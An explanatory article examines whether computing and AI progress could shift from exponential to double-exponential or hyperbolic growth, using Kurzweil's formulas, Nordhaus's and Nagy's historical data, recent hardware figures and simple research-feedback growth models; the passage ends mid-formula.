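# Will digital technology shift to double-exponential growth, and what evidence would show it?

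## What is double-exponential growth, and what would a shift into it mean?

Double-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate itself rises exponentially. Each doubling takes less time than the one before, though the time never shrinks to zero. The best-known trends in digital technology are exponential, which means their percentage growth rate stays the same. In 2001 the American inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed that computing had never grown at a constant percentage rate. People are again asking whether growth could be double-exponential because AI systems now help build new AI systems.

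### Exponential growth and the logarithmic chart

A savings account that pays 7% a year doubles in about ten years. It does so whether it holds a hundred dollars or a million, and that is the mark of exponential growth: the doubling time depends neither on the date nor on how much there already is. If y is the quantity and t the time in years, then

ln y = a + g·t

where ln is the natural logarithm, a fixes the starting level and g is the growth rate, compounded continuously. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, or roughly 0.69/g.

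Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, is the standard example of exponential growth. According to Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023), it has held for more than fifty years. Fifty years at that pace make 25 doublings, a factor of about 34 million. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train an AI model, has grown much faster. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that it has grown by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010, a doubling time of 5.6 months. Both trends are still exponential. Double-exponential growth would require the doubling time itself to shrink, but people who say AI is "accelerating" often mean only that its doubling time is short.

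On an ordinary chart, exponential growth looks flat for a long time and then shoots up, and the point where it seems to take off depends on where the chart ends. A logarithmic axis removes this illusion by placing equal multiplications at equal distances, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and faster-than-exponential growth curves upward. Gordon Moore drew his original 1965 graph this way, from a handful of data points.

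Over a short stretch, a double exponential looks like a straight line on a logarithmic chart, so it can be mistaken for an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil (2001) points out a similar problem in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. People underestimate exponential growth because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks straight on a linear chart.

### Three ways to leave the straight line

A double exponential puts an exponential where the straight line used to be:

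ln y = a + b·exp(θt)

with b and θ positive. The growth rate at time t is then bθ·exp(θt). It doubles every ln 2/θ years, and over the same span the doubling time halves. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, used this formula when they tested Kurzweil's proposal against historical data.

Hyperbolic growth is more violent. Its formula is

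ln y = a − k·ln(T − t)

where k is positive and T is a fixed future date. The growth rate, k/(T − t), passes every bound as T approaches, the doubling time falls in a straight line to zero, and infinitely many doublings fit into a finite number of years. Mathematicians call the date T a singularity. No physical quantity can reach infinity, so, as Nagy and colleagues note, a trend that really is hyperbolic must break down before T. That does not make the formula useless. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, argues that such a model can fit present and near-future growth accurately even though it fails later. Kurzweil himself preferred the double exponential partly on these grounds. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy.

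"Superexponential" is the family name for any growth faster than exponential, these two kinds included.

A trend break is a much milder change than a shift to double-exponential growth. The quantity follows one exponential until some date and a steeper one afterwards, so a logarithmic chart shows two straight lines that meet at a kink. The doubling time drops once and then stays constant.

Exponential, double-exponential and hyperbolic growth differ in how each doubling of y changes the growth rate. In exponential growth, the rate stays the same. In double-exponential growth, each doubling adds the same amount to the rate, because the formula above can be rearranged as growth rate = θ·(ln y − a), and every doubling raises ln y by about 0.69. The rate keeps rising without limit but is finite at any given time. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling multiplies the rate by the same factor, which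 makes the rate infinite within a finite time.

A modest change in how strongly progress speeds up further progress can move a model from double-exponential growth to growth that becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg reports calculations by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which a growth rate of 1 + ln y produces a double exponential, while a rate of 1 + (ln y)² reaches infinity in finite time.

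### One example in numbers

Take three quantities that all start at 1 and grow at first by about one doubling a year.

The steady exponential doubles once a year forever. In the double exponential, the growth rate itself doubles every five years, from one doubling a year at the start to two after five years and four after ten, so t years contain (5/ln 2)·(2^(t/5) − 1) doublings. In the hyperbola, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the first takes a year, the next 0.9 years and the next 0.81. The first n doublings take 10·(1 − 0.9ⁿ) years, which never exceeds ten years, however large n becomes.

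| Doublings completed after | Steady exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 5 years | 5 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 8 years | 8 | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| 9 years | 9 | 17.9 | 21.9 |
| 10 years | 10 | 21.6 | infinitely many |

The three curves are hard to tell apart for the first couple of years. After one year the double exponential is only 5% above the steady trend, a difference well within the noise of most measurements of technology. After five years the steady trend has grown 32-fold, the hyperbola about 96-fold and the double exponential about 150-fold. Both superexponential curves are now clearly above the steady one but still close to each other, and the hyperbola doesn't overtake the double exponential until about seven and a half years. Someone who ranked the curves by their progress at year five would therefore mistake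 the hyperbola, which is the explosive one, for the milder of the two.

By year ten the curves no longer look alike. The steady exponential has grown about a thousandfold and the double exponential more than three-million-fold, while the hyperbola is undefined.

A trend break can look much like double-exponential growth in the same data. Suppose a quantity doubles once a year for two years and then switches to a steady 1.74 doublings a year. By year five it has doubled 7.2 times, the same as the double exponential, and until then the two never differ by more than a third of a doubling. By year ten it has doubled about 16 times, compared with 21.6 for the double exponential.

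Real series behave like the example. When Nagy and colleagues fitted competing curves to six measures of information technology, the curves were close together over the years with data but diverged widely when extended a few decades. Epoch AI had the same difficulty with recent AI models in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). Several accelerating curves performed well for any single measure, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

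*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) uses the rule behind the table's hyperbola, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, to forecast when AI systems would outdo the best human programmers at an AI company. Lifland gave superexponential growth a probability of 45% and ordinary exponential growth the same; Jurkovic gave 40% and 50%. With their central estimate of a 4.5-month doubling time in March 2025, the superexponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months, near the end of 2028. They needed the curve only up to the level of the superhuman programmer, but the 2028 date shows how much depends on the choice between two curves they rated about equally likely. They have since published a revised model.

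### What counts as a new regime

A regime here is a law of growth that holds for a long time, and a regime shift is a lasting change in that law. One fast year is not a regime shift, because a single strong product can raise a measure suddenly without changing how fast it grows afterward. On a logarithmic chart, the line would jump and then continue parallel to its old path.

A trend break counts as a shift from one exponential trend to a faster one. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a recent candidate: Epoch AI's index of AI capability began to rise 90% faster in April 2024. A single acceleration like this can't establish a shift into double-exponential growth, which requires the growth rate to keep rising by a similar proportion over similar periods of time.

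Economic history offers an example of growth regimes. The economist Robin Hanson, whose work Sandberg summarises, fitted world output over the past two million years with three exponential modes that correspond roughly to hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000 years, 909 years and 6.3 years. Growth ran at a roughly constant rate within each era, and the transitions between eras were quick. The separate modes fitted Hanson's series better than a hyperbola did, although over a long enough period a series of abrupt shifts to faster growth resembles one continuously accelerating curve.

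Under a steady exponential, the next five years bring as many doublings as the last five, so forecasters can extend the past rate. After a trend break, they can do so again once they have noticed the new rate. Under the double exponential in the example, each five-year period brings twice as many doublings as the one before (7.2, then 14.4, then 28.9), so a forecast that extends the latest measured pace will be too low every time, and by a growing margin.

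### Two claims under one name

People who speak of double-exponential growth in technology may be making one of two claims. Kurzweil made a historical one. He held that the growth rate of computing, and of technology in general, has been rising exponentially all along. If he is right, digital technology will not shift to double-exponential growth, because the present is already a later, steeper part of the same curve.

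The other claim is that technology has grown at a roughly steady exponential rate and that this rate is now about to rise. The reason is specific to AI. If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI (a research feedback loop), the growth rate could start to climb. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers whether this process has already begun, after several unusually quick model releases in 2026, and concludes that it is too early to tell.

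Kurzweil's thesis and the feedback argument need different evidence. A century of computer prices is relevant to Kurzweil's thesis, but no machine did AI research for nearly all of that century, so the price record is not enough to determine what happens when machines do. Similarly, a burst of progress in 2026 would not validate Kurzweil's historical thesis if earlier data contradicted it. His thesis also describes a growth rate that rises over decades, while the feedback argument concerns changes within a few years.

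### Where a shift could appear

Digital technology is a stack of layers, and acceleration could show up in one without showing up in the others.

The usual measure of hardware, the bottom layer, is price-performance, the number of calculations per second that a fixed sum of money buys after adjusting for inflation. Training compute depends on both hardware and budgets, and Epoch AI attributes most of its growth since 2010 to higher spending. The growth rate of training compute could therefore rise because investors increase their spending faster, even if chips improve no faster than before.

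The next layer is methods, measured by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a better method reaches the same level of AI performance with half the compute. The feedback loop would act on methods first. It is usually measured by uplift, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a piece of work or a whole research programme.

Two measures track what the resulting systems can do. The 50% time horizon, which the research organisation METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that an AI model succeeds at in half of its attempts, where length is the time a skilled human would need. It measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work on its own, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks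 into one score, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out its method.

The top layer is economic output, the value of the goods and services that an economy produces, after inflation.

The definitions above do not apply directly to the ECI. Operations, dollars and hours can meaningfully double because they have a natural zero, which ECI points lack. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, and only changes in the slope are meaningful. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that relationship holds, a straight line in ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and exponential growth in ECI corresponds to double-exponential growth in the time horizon.

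Growth also does not pass unchanged from one layer to the next. If each doubling of the time horizon takes more doublings of compute than the last, computing power could grow double-exponentially while the time horizon grew at a steady exponential rate. Capability could also accelerate while compute grew steadily, if methods improved faster. An AI system that handles week-long programming tasks adds to economic output only once firms use it.

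## Has computing grown faster than exponentially in the past?

Computing grew faster than exponentially over the twentieth century as a whole. The cost of a calculation fell far faster in the 1990s than in the 1900s, so no single exponential fits both decades. Researchers disagree about how the pace rose. Kurzweil saw one smooth curve, while others see fairly steady growth with one or two jumps. Processors of the early 2020s fell well short of Kurzweil's curve.

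### Kurzweil's 49 machines

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 in constant dollars bought on 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The points bent upward on a logarithmic axis. Price-performance had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966. By 2001, he wrote, it was doubling every year.

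The machines use five successive technologies: mechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In Kurzweil's view, each technology improves until engineers exhaust its potential, and then another replaces it. He therefore expected the trend to outlive Moore's law, which he thought would end by 2019.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he fitted a formula to the twentieth-century data. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then

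log₁₀ S = 6.00 · 3.40^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.00

This is a double exponential whose growth rate multiplies by 3.4 each century, or doubles about every 57 years. The formula gives a doubling time of 4.1 years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The doubling time doesn't reach one year until about 2015, so the essay's "every year" was slightly faster than the formula gave at the time.

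Kurzweil used the curve to forecast what computing power would cost in specific years. He put the capacity of a human brain at 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023 and one cent to buy it around 2037. He expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, the capacity of ten billion brains, around 2049. The brain figure is disputable (Kurzweil himself gave 10¹⁹ for a simulation that includes the details of every neuron), but the hardware forecast can be checked without it.

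### A break around 1944

*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, by the economist William Nordhaus (2007), covers a larger collection of 253 devices and starts from calculation by hand. In his units, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computing power of one. No single test covers both an adding machine and a modern PC, so he linked addition times for the early machines, formulas that also count memory and word length for many of the postwar ones, and benchmark programs for recent ones.

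A chained index like this could accumulate large errors over a trillionfold increase in computing power. To check it, Nordhaus had a colleague time a 1.7 GHz Dell on billions of additions and multiplications. By this direct measurement, the Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person with a pencil, compared with 410 billion times by the chained index.

Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, with nearly all the fall coming after the Second World War. Nordhaus tested for a change in the trend and found that it most likely came in 1944, though neighbouring years fitted almost as well.

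The table below shows Nordhaus's estimates of how fast costs fell in each period. The rates compound continuously, so 69% a year means price-performance doubles annually. For each period after 1945, the last column gives the doubling time from Kurzweil's formula at the middle of the period.

| Period | Fall in cost per year (Nordhaus) | Doubling time (Nordhaus) | Doubling time (Kurzweil's formula) |
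|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6%, not distinguishable from zero | no clear trend | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
| 1945–1955 | 45% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 43% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 22% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 61% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The two accounts differ most before 1945. Kurzweil's formula implies that price-performance rose about 25,000-fold between 1900 and 1945. In Nordhaus's data, the median cost of a million units of computing power fell less than sixfold, from $146 for devices of the late nineteenth century to $26 for those of the 1940s. Nordhaus warned that his early figures are rough, because he had reasonably reliable prices and performance for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the early machines varied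 by as much as a factor of three. Errors of that size can't explain the gap. The choice of machines may explain more of it, since Kurzweil plotted famous ones and Nordhaus's dollar figures are medians.

After 1945, Nordhaus's rates and Kurzweil's formula agree much better. The rates add up to about 41 doublings by 2006, and the formula gives 38. Nordhaus's regression also has a second significant acceleration, in 1985. Costs fell by 37% a year between 1945 and 1980 and by 64% a year after that. Kurzweil's formula gives 36% for the middle of the first period and 53% for the middle of the second, so the electronic era, split into two halves, does look like his curve.

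Nordhaus's decade-by-decade data on computing don't show double-exponential growth. In a double exponential, the growth rate should rise by a similar proportion each decade, but in his data it rose in only one of the five steps between postwar periods. The rate of improvement fell for three decades in a row after World War II, to less than half its starting level, and then more than tripled. Nordhaus could not determine exactly when the slowdown happened or what caused it.

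The computer scientist Jim Gray had already divided this history into three exponentials in *What Next?* (1999). He estimated that price-performance doubled every seven years from 1890 until the transistor took over around 1960, and every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985. His seven-year doubling time for the early period falls between Kurzweil's three years and Nordhaus's finding of no trend. All three agree that computing improved faster after the war than before it, but the estimated size of the change depends heavily on how one values a mechanical calculator.

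### Six series and four curves

Nagy and colleagues tested statistically whether computing has grown faster than exponentially, using data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. The data cover three functions of information technology: storing information, transmitting it and calculating with it. Each function has one series for raw performance (such as storage per unit of volume or instructions per second) and one for performance per dollar, making six in total. Because the series measure what a technology does, a single one can cover everything from punch cards to optical discs, or from mechanical calculators to supercomputers. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. Koh and Magee had concluded that all six grew roughly exponentially.

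Like Koh and Magee, the team included a machine only if it beat every earlier machine. The series traces the frontier of the technology, so missing data on ordinary machines don't matter.

Unlike Koh and Magee, the team allowed errors to be correlated, with a correlation that weakens as observations lie further apart in time. A technology that is ahead of its trend one year is usually still ahead the next, so two neighbouring data points provide less information than two independent ones would. A method that ignores this will find "significant" bends too easily.

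They then fitted a flexible formula to each series:

ln y = (1/λ) · ln(1 + λ(α + βt))

Here α sets the level, β the pace, and λ the shape. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes the straight line of exponential growth. A positive λ means growth is slower than exponential. A negative λ gives a hyperbola, in which the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year, 0.69 times the size of λ. With a λ of −0.1, for example, the doubling time would shrink by about 25 days a year until it reached zero.

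The test for exponential growth is then whether λ could be zero. In all six series, λ was negative by a statistically significant margin, so the team rejected the plain exponential. Each fit also gives a date at which the hyperbola becomes infinite, but the dates were too uncertain to mean much.

The test shows that the doubling times shrank, but not that the true curve is a hyperbola, because λ tends to come out negative for any series that bends upward, whether smoothly or at a single kink. So the team compared four curves: the plain exponential, the hyperbola, Kurzweil's double exponential, and a two-piece exponential that changes slope once. Choosing the date of that change by eye is risky. The investor Steve Jurvetson had warned them that one can tell almost any story by picking the right segments. They instead used the date that made the observations most probable.

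A curve with more adjustable numbers has an advantage in such a contest, because it can bend to fit accidents in the data. Nagy and colleagues corrected for this with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters:

BIC = k · ln n − 2 · ln L

where k is the number of parameters, n the number of data points, and L the likelihood, which measures how probable the observed data are under the best-fitting version of the curve. Lower is better. Each extra parameter adds ln n to the score, so it pays for itself only if it makes the data at least √n times as probable. With 25 data points, that means five times as probable. The plain exponential had four parameters, two of which described the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential had five each, and the two-piece exponential had six.

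The two-piece exponential did best despite its larger penalty, beating the hyperbola in all six series except bandwidth in kilobits per second. The double exponential came third overall, scoring worse than the hyperbola in four series. But the differences between these three were too small for the team to rank them confidently. The team could clearly rule out only the plain exponential, which a separate test also rejected in favour of the two-piece curve in all six series.

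The two-piece curve scored best, but the team trusted it least for forecasting. They expected it to predict poorly, since a technology that has had two trends could have a third. Nordhaus had treated the 1940s as a technological revolution, but the team declined to interpret their own break dates that way. They could not rule out that the double exponential would predict best, and they cautioned that a good fit to past data is an unreliable guide to the future.

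Their paper is the best statistical evidence that information technology grew superexponentially over the long run, but it is much weaker support for Kurzweil's more specific claim of double-exponential growth. A double exponential remained possible, but a single step up explained the data at least as well, and the two have very different implications for what happens next.

### Hardware after the fitted data

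Koh and Magee published their data in 2006, and Kurzweil's formula is older. Later hardware is a fairer test because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit it.

By the early 2010s several individual trends had weakened. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Muehlhauser and Rieber, follows them up to 2014. The clock speed of processors stopped growing exponentially in 2004, and manufacturers began putting several processing cores on one chip instead. The capacity of dynamic memory chips, which hold a computer's working data, had quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled only once. Its doubling time therefore lengthened from 18 months to two years and then to four, whereas double-exponential growth requires the doubling time to shorten.

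The cost of hard drive storage had fallen exponentially for about thirty years when floods in Thailand destroyed several factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed comparatively flat.

Computations per dollar held up better. Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series with newer processors and found that it was still growing exponentially after inflation. That counts against a stall, but continued growth at a steady exponential rate would also count against Kurzweil's formula, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

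Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 can be checked directly. The figures come from *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a forum post that defends his trend, and from the discussion below it. They depend on numerical precision, the number of bits a processor uses to represent each number. Processors handle 8-bit numbers much faster than 32-bit ones, and many AI programs can tolerate the loss of accuracy. Some chips can also skip half of the multiplications when the data contain zeros in a set pattern. This shortcut, called sparsity, doubles the advertised speed. Kurzweil's formula counts calculations but doesn't specify a precision, so the table gives several versions.

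| Processor on sale in 2023 | Arithmetic counted | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 190-fold |
| AMD RX 7600 | 32-bit | 7.9 × 10¹³ | 130-fold |
| Nvidia H100 | 8-bit with sparsity | 1.3 × 10¹⁴ | 77-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 24-fold |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 | 8-bit with sparsity | 8.3 × 10¹⁴ | 12-fold |

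Every version misses. Converting Kurzweil's dollars, from around 2000, to 2023 dollars would narrow the gap by less than a factor of two. Counting the price of a whole computer would widen it again, because these prices cover only the processor or graphics card. Nordhaus gave a 2005 example of an $809 Dell computer with a $218 processor.

Chip makers' profits might also explain the shortfall. One commenter argued that scarcity had inflated Nvidia's prices, with reported margins of 80 to 90%, and that at competitive prices $1,000 would buy more than 10¹⁵ calculations per second. That would still be short of the forecast. Another commenter pointed out that the argument wouldn't apply to AMD's RX 7600, because AMD's operating income in 2023 was only about $0.4 billion on $23 billion of revenue, which left little room to cut prices.

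The post nevertheless concluded that the trend had persisted "essentially unabated" through 2023. A chart of the whole century can easily give that impression. Kurzweil's formula spans 21 powers of ten between 1900 and 2023, so a hundredfold shortfall moves a point by only about a tenth of the chart's height. Measured in time, the RX 7600 offered what the formula had predicted for 2016, and the RTX 4090, by the most generous count, offered what it had predicted for late 2019. A lag of three to seven years after more than a century is respectable for a long-range forecast. But it is poor evidence of continuing acceleration, because the formula's growth rate was supposed to be highest in exactly the years when hardware fell behind.

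Recent growth rates also suggest that computing has not kept growing faster than exponentially. A former chip designer who commented on the post used Wikipedia's list of the cheapest computing of each period to time successive hundredfold improvements in price-performance. These took six years (1997 to 2003), nine years (2003 to 2012) and eleven years (2012 to 2023), which correspond to doubling times of about 0.9, 1.4 and 1.7 years. By Kurzweil's formula, price-performance should have risen about 2,500-fold from 2012 to 2023 instead of a hundredfold. Three intervals from one list are weak evidence of a trend, and the start and end points depend on which machines the list includes. But the slowdown is too large to be explained by rounding, and the post mentions other analyses that found still slower growth, with a doubling time of two to three years.

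With a doubling time in that range, price-performance would have grown by a factor of two to three between 2023 and 2026. Kurzweil's formula predicts about 10¹⁷ calculations per second per $1,000 in 2026. Even from the most favorable figure in the table, hardware would have had to improve more than a hundredfold over those three years to reach that level.

The post's response to such numbers was that analyses of recent hardware cover only graphics processors, and that any single technology follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then flattening. On this view, the slowdown is the flat end of one S-curve, and a new kind of hardware could restore the long-run pace. In the post's forecasts for 2030, computing becomes about ten times cheaper if the recent exponential continues, and roughly a thousand times cheaper if growth follows the superexponential curve.

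A succession of S-curves doesn't by itself produce a rising growth rate, though. *Moore's Law over 125 years* (2023), an investor's account of the same history, also describes technologies replacing one another, but concludes that computing follows a "pure exponential" over the long run. The combined curve bends upward, instead of staying straight, if each new technology improves faster than the one it replaces. The vacuum tube clearly improved faster than the mechanical calculation it replaced. So far the graphics processor has not given overall price-performance a comparable boost.

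Commenters also raised physical limits. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that price-performance can improve even if chips stop becoming faster, because larger production runs and better manufacturing can make them cheaper. That is true, and it could keep the trend going for some time. But for growth to be double-exponential, prices would then have to fall at an ever-increasing rate.

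### The population curve that pointed to 2026

Superexponential fits have failed before. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Mora and Amiot showed that a hyperbola closely fit the growth of world population. Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales recount in *The singularity as a phase transition* (2011) that the curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

The Slate Star Codex blog post *1960* attributes faster-than-exponential growth to a feedback loop in which more people produce more technology, and more technology supports more people. In its simplified model, the world starts with 100 million people in the year 1. The first doubling takes a thousand years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The population reaches 1.6 billion by 1875 and becomes infinite before 2000.

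Von Foerster and his colleagues predicted a doomsday in which people would die from crowding, not an infinite population. In 2011 Nagy, Farmer and Gonzales reported that the trend was breaking down, mostly because people were having fewer children. The old curve showed no sign of that change. It had fitted because of a long-running feedback between population and technology, and stopped fitting when that feedback weakened.

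Nagy and colleagues argued from this episode that forecasters should take hyperbolic trends more seriously, because if a curve reaches infinity on a known date, growth must change before then. Kurzweil's double exponential sets no such deadline, because it stays finite at every date. Growth can still depart from it, but a slow departure is harder to notice than a failure to reach infinity on a predicted date, particularly on a logarithmic chart that covers a century.

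## What could make the growth rate itself keep rising?

The growth rate keeps rising as long as the effort behind progress grows faster than progress gets harder. That effort can come from money and researchers that increase independently of the technology, or from a feedback loop in which the technology improves the research that improves it. Independent increases in effort produce a double exponential only if past discoveries make new percentage gains neither easier nor harder. A feedback loop strong enough to raise the growth rate usually makes the technology grow faster than a double exponential and become infinite at a finite date.

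### Kurzweil's two derivations

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil works with the power of computing, V (calculations per second per unit of cost), and the world's knowledge of how to build computers, W. He assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

Here c₁ and c₂ are constants, and dW/dt is the amount by which W increases per unit of time. Substituting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. The growth rate is this increase divided by W, which is the constant c₁c₂. This feedback therefore produces only ordinary exponential growth, in which doubling the knowledge doubles the yearly addition but leaves the percentage increase the same.

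Kurzweil then adds the resources devoted to computing, N, and assumes that they grow exponentially too, as N = c₃·exp(c₄t). Knowledge now grows in proportion to resources times computing power:

dW/dt = c₂NV = c₁c₂c₃·exp(c₄t)·W

The growth rate of W is now c₁c₂c₃·exp(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. Adding it up over time gives

ln W = constant + (c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·exp(c₄t)

and that is a double exponential.

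The second exponential comes entirely from growth in resources, N. If resources stopped growing, the growth rate of knowledge would stop rising. The equations imply that this growth rate doubles exactly as often as resources do. In the formula Kurzweil fitted to twentieth-century machines, it doubles about every 57 years, so resources would have grown by only 1.2% a year. Had they grown by 3% a year, the growth rate would have risen twentyfold over the century instead of 3.4-fold. The derivation gives the right kind of curve, but it matches his data only if resources grew oddly slowly.

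His other derivation has no outside resources. It starts from

dW/dt = W + W·ln W

The extra term stands for a network effect. Kurzweil argued that the value of a network to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users, n, so that all the users together get a value proportional to n·log n. To solve the equation, write x for ln W. The growth rate of W is then dx/dt, and the equation becomes dx/dt = 1 + x. If W starts at 1, x starts at 0, and the solution is x = e^t − 1, or

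W = exp(e^t − 1)

The appendix prints exp(e^t), which solves the equation without its first term. Both are double exponentials.

The result depends heavily on the logarithm. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, had proposed that a network of n users is worth n². Kurzweil thought this was too high, because the Internet doesn't become twice as valuable to him when it doubles in size. If W² replaces W·ln W in the equation, knowledge becomes infinite at t = 0.69, before the double exponential has tripled.

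### What happens if resources respond to knowledge

Sandberg pointed out a gap in Kurzweil's first derivation in his 2010 survey. Better technology should enrich the economy that pays for computers, but in the equations, resources for computing (N) grow at a fixed pace regardless of knowledge (W). Sandberg wrote that with any positive feedback from knowledge to resources, the same equations reach infinity in finite time.

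Suppose that a 1% increase in knowledge raises resources by ε%, where ε may be very small. Then N is proportional to W^ε, and

dW/dt = c·W^(1+ε)

If W starts at 1, it becomes infinite at t = 1/(cε). A smaller ε postpones the date but doesn't remove it.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, solved this equation for exponents only just above 1. (The Vinge of the title is Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1993 that machines smarter than people would speed up progress.) He wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n, set c to 1, and obtained

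x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n

which is infinite at t = n. For a technology that at first doubles once a year, an exponent of 2 leads to infinity after 1.4 years, 1.1 after 14 years and 1.01 after 144 years. Only an exponent of exactly 1 gives a plain exponential.

The double exponential, whose growth rate is 1 + ln x, is just as sensitive to small changes. Raising that rate to the power (n + 1)/n makes x infinite at t = n. Moravec found triple and quadruple exponentials, which lie between the double exponential and growth that becomes infinite in finite time, by multiplying the growth rate by logarithms of logarithms. An equally slight change makes each of these curves infinite in finite time too.

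An earlier note, Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looks at what happens when computers gradually join human researchers. Each discovery there multiplies computing speed, so V = exp(W). A fixed number of people working without help add to W at a steady rate, and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law. With computers contributing in proportion to their speed,

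dW/dt = 1 + V

where the 1 is the human contribution. The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which becomes infinite at t = 0.

If people alone would double computing speed every two years, machines nearly nine years before the model's speed becomes infinite are only 5% faster than Moore's law would have made them. Two years before that point, computers contribute as much as people do, and the growth rate is twice what people alone would produce. Almost all of the visible acceleration comes in those last two years.

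Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker versions. Speed still became infinite in a finite time when it grew as the exponential of the square root of W, or even of its fourth root. It stayed finite when it was proportional to W. Growth to infinity returned when total computing power grew as W², as it would if knowledge increased both the number of computers and the power of each.

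In a discussion with Moravec and Vinge that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil answered that a power above 1 is hard to justify theoretically. His doubts about infinite knowledge add little to this, because strong feedback that reaches a physical limit also stays finite, and it need not follow a double exponential before reaching that limit.

### The research equation

Growth economists usually put the problem in a form that goes back to a 1995 model by Charles Jones. Let A be the level of technology and R the research input, such as the number of researchers. Leaving out a constant,

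growth rate of A = R^λ · A^(φ−1)

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more research is done at the same time. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but less than doubles it if λ is below 1, for example because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. If φ is 1, a research team of fixed size raises technology by the same percentage every year. The percentage shrinks as technology advances if φ is below 1 and grows if φ is above 1. Kurzweil's first derivation is the special case in which λ and φ are both 1 and R is his N.

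Suppose R grows at a steady rate n. With φ below 1, the growth rate of A can stay constant only if the increase in research exactly offsets the increase in difficulty. Research pushes the growth rate up by λn a year, and difficulty pulls it down by (1 − φ) times the growth rate itself. The two balance when

growth rate of A = λn/(1 − φ)

This is steady exponential growth, but it lasts only as long as research keeps growing.

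If φ equals 1, the growth rate of A is R^λ. That rate rises exponentially when R does, so A grows double-exponentially. If φ is above 1, each advance makes the next percentage gain easier, and A becomes infinite at a finite date even if R never grows.

In the table below, λ is 1, research grows by 5% a year, and technology starts out growing by 10% a year. The rates compound continuously.

| Growth rate of A in year | φ = 0.5 | φ = 0.9 | φ = 1 | φ = 1.5 |
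|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 12% | 13% | 18% |
| 10 | 10% | 15% | 16% | 47% |
| 20 | 10% | 20% | 27% | infinite in year 14 |
| 40 | 10% | 32% | 74% | – |
| 80 | 10% | 47% | 546% | – |

If research doubles every 14 years, the technology doubles every seven years forever when φ is 0.5, but when φ is 1, its growth rate doubles every 14 years.

The column for φ = 0.9 matters most in practice. After ten years the technology has improved 3.4-fold, compared with 3.7-fold under the true double exponential, a gap that measurement error could easily hide. Yet its growth rate has a ceiling of 50% a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a general formula that explains the resemblance. In the symbols used here,

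proportional change in the growth rate = λn − (1 − φ) · growth rate

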